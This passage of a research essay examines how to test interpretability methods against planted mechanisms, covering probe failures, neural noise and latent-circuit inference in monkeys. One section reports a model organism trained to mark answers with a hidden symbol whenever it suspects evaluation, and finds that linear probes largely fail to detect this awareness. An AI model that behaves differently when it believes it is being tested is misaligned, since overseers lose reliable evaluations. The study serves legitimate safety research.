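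A method can also score highly and still miss part of the mechanism. Muratore and Mathis trained their method on multiple-choice questions with letters as labels, then changed the labels to digits. Copying the position from a digit-labelled question into a letter-labelled one worked in more than 92 per cent of cases. Copying into a digit-labelled question worked in less than half, although the model answered 95 per cent of digit-labelled questions correctly. The model must therefore rely on something besides the directions the method found when the labels are digits.

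Even the value of a variable can be uncertain in an ordinary model. In an experiment on school science questions, Muratore and Mathis trained their method on either the correct answers or the model's own answers, then tested it on 111 pairs where the model had answered the source question wrongly. A successful swap should transfer that wrong answer. This happened in 85.9 per cent of cases after training on the model's answers, and in 72.1 per cent after training on the correct ones. A probe trained on correct labels could have the same weakness, because those labels may differ from what the model computed. *MIB* avoids the issue by leaving out examples that the model gets wrong, so its results don't apply to the mechanism behind those errors.

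### A planted behaviour with an unknown mechanism

Training a large language model to have a hidden property is another compromise. The experimenter knows how the model should behave but not how it produces the behaviour. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* to test whether probes can detect that a model has recognised a prompt as a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that write the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training removed most explicit remarks about being tested but kept the symbol. They then used the symbol to label each response.

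The label responds, as it should, to whether the model is told it is being evaluated. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model wrote the symbol in 5 per cent of its answers, and in 94.3 per cent when the instructions said it was being evaluated. When the instructions said it wasn't being evaluated, the rate fell below 1 per cent on every dataset that Donnelly and colleagues tested this way. But on tasks that involved software tools, the rate stayed low even when the instructions mentioned an evaluation. The symbol was also more closely associated with signs of a test question, such as a fixed answer format, than with suspicion about the purpose of a request.

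Donnelly and colleagues built ten linear probes on the original model and used them to predict the symbol from the trained model's activations. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen response with the symbol above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The best probe had a median score of 0.661 across four datasets. It scored 0.794 on ordinary conversations but was close to chance on two datasets designed to study awareness of evaluation. Another probe scored 0.931 on a set of reasoning problems, but those prompts began with "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the symbol with a score of 0.973.

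A direction can influence a behaviour without predicting it, which is the reverse of the usual problem, where a variable can be decoded but the model doesn't use it. A direction calculated from contrasting prompts about evaluation and deployment scored only 0.443 on a dataset called Triggers, but adding it to the activations raised the share of answers with the symbol from 4.8 to 45.7 per cent, and subtracting it reduced the share to zero. This may be partly because Donnelly and colleagues changed six layers but made the prediction from one. A large change to the activations can also affect the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

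Without a known mechanism, the poor scores have several possible explanations. The model may store its judgement in a form that a linear probe can't read, or the extra training may have moved it to a different direction. The model may also not yet have formed a judgement at the best position for the probes, which was just before it began to reason. An experimenter who had planted the variable in a known place could check each explanation. The study does show that ten plausible probes were unreliable on a large model, which experiments on small planted networks can't show.

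### Noise and missing neurons

Brains have noisy neurons and incomplete recordings, which artificial networks usually do not. Suppose a variable with two equally common values raises or lowers each neuron's activity by a tenth of the standard deviation of the noise. The best probe on one neuron is right 54 per cent of the time. If the noise is independent across neurons, accuracy rises to 84 per cent with 100 neurons and 99.9 per cent with 1,000. But if 1 per cent of the noise variance is common to all neurons, accuracy is 83 per cent with 1,000 neurons and cannot exceed about 84 per cent with any number.

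Whether a probe finds a variable in a brain depends on the recording as well as the brain, just as the number of recorded units and the choice of stimuli can change which model fits best. To account for this, an experimenter can make a planted network's activity more like a recording by keeping only a random sample of units and adding noise of realistic size and correlations, then measure the error rates again. The new rates would be a better guide to neuroscience than those from complete, noise-free activations. Neuroscientists would still be limited because they can rarely change one variable inside a brain without changing others.

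### From recurrent networks to monkeys

Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, developed a method on artificial networks, where they could check its answers, before applying it to a brain. It looks for a small circuit that could have produced the recorded activity. If y is the activity of all the neurons and x the activity of the small circuit's nodes, the model is

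y = Qx,

dx/dt = −x + f(w_rec x + w_in u),

z = w_out x.

The matrix Q spreads the nodes' activity over the neurons. The second equation describes how the nodes change over time, given the connections between them (w_rec) and the inputs u. The function f sets negative values to zero, and z is the behaviour. The method fits Q and the connections jointly to the neural activity and behaviour, so unlike a probe, it gives a hypothesis about how the variables affect one another.

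Langdon and Engel trained a recurrent network of 50 units to judge either the colour or the direction of moving dots, depending on a cue. They then fitted a circuit with eight nodes: two each for the cue, colour, motion and choice. The circuit explained 96 per cent of the variance in the network's activity on test data. The motion cue inhibits the colour nodes and the colour cue inhibits the motion nodes, so the irrelevant information doesn't reach the choice.

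A good fit doesn't prove that the network works this way, so they made two further checks. The first used the network's own connections, W_rec, which the method had not used. If the small circuit is right, QᵀW_recQ should equal w_rec. The two matrices correlated at 0.89. For the second check, they weakened the inhibition from the motion cue to the colour nodes in the small circuit. The circuit then responded to colour when it should have responded to motion. The corresponding change to the full network's connections had the same effect.

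This is the kind of test Lindsay recommends, since nobody planted the mechanism and the analysis predicted the result of an experiment. Langdon and Engel also trained 200 networks on the task and fitted circuits to each. Repeated fits to the same network gave almost the same connections, with a correlation of 0.98. The connections varied about four times as much between networks and formed three clusters. Circuits from one cluster fitted networks from another less well, so the circuits reflected differences between the networks as well as what the task requires.

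Langdon and Engel then applied the method to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing the same task, and found similar suppression of irrelevant information. Earlier analyses of the same recordings, which looked for directions that correlate with colour and motion, had found little suppression. Langdon and Engel showed, by changing their artificial networks, that such methods tend to pick out activity that doesn't affect behaviour. Probes have the same problem when they find a variable that the network doesn't use, and here it may have led researchers to dismiss a correct explanation.

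The evidence for the monkeys is weaker than for the artificial networks, because Langdon and Engel could not compare the inferred circuit with the brain's connections or change those connections to test it. The method is also limited to mechanisms that a circuit of eight nodes can express, which is Lindsay's worry about simple answers. A planted test could address part of this uncertainty. An experimenter could build recurrent networks that solve the task with and without suppression, sample as many neurons from each as the monkey recordings contain, add noise, and count how often suppression appears in the inferred circuits for each group.
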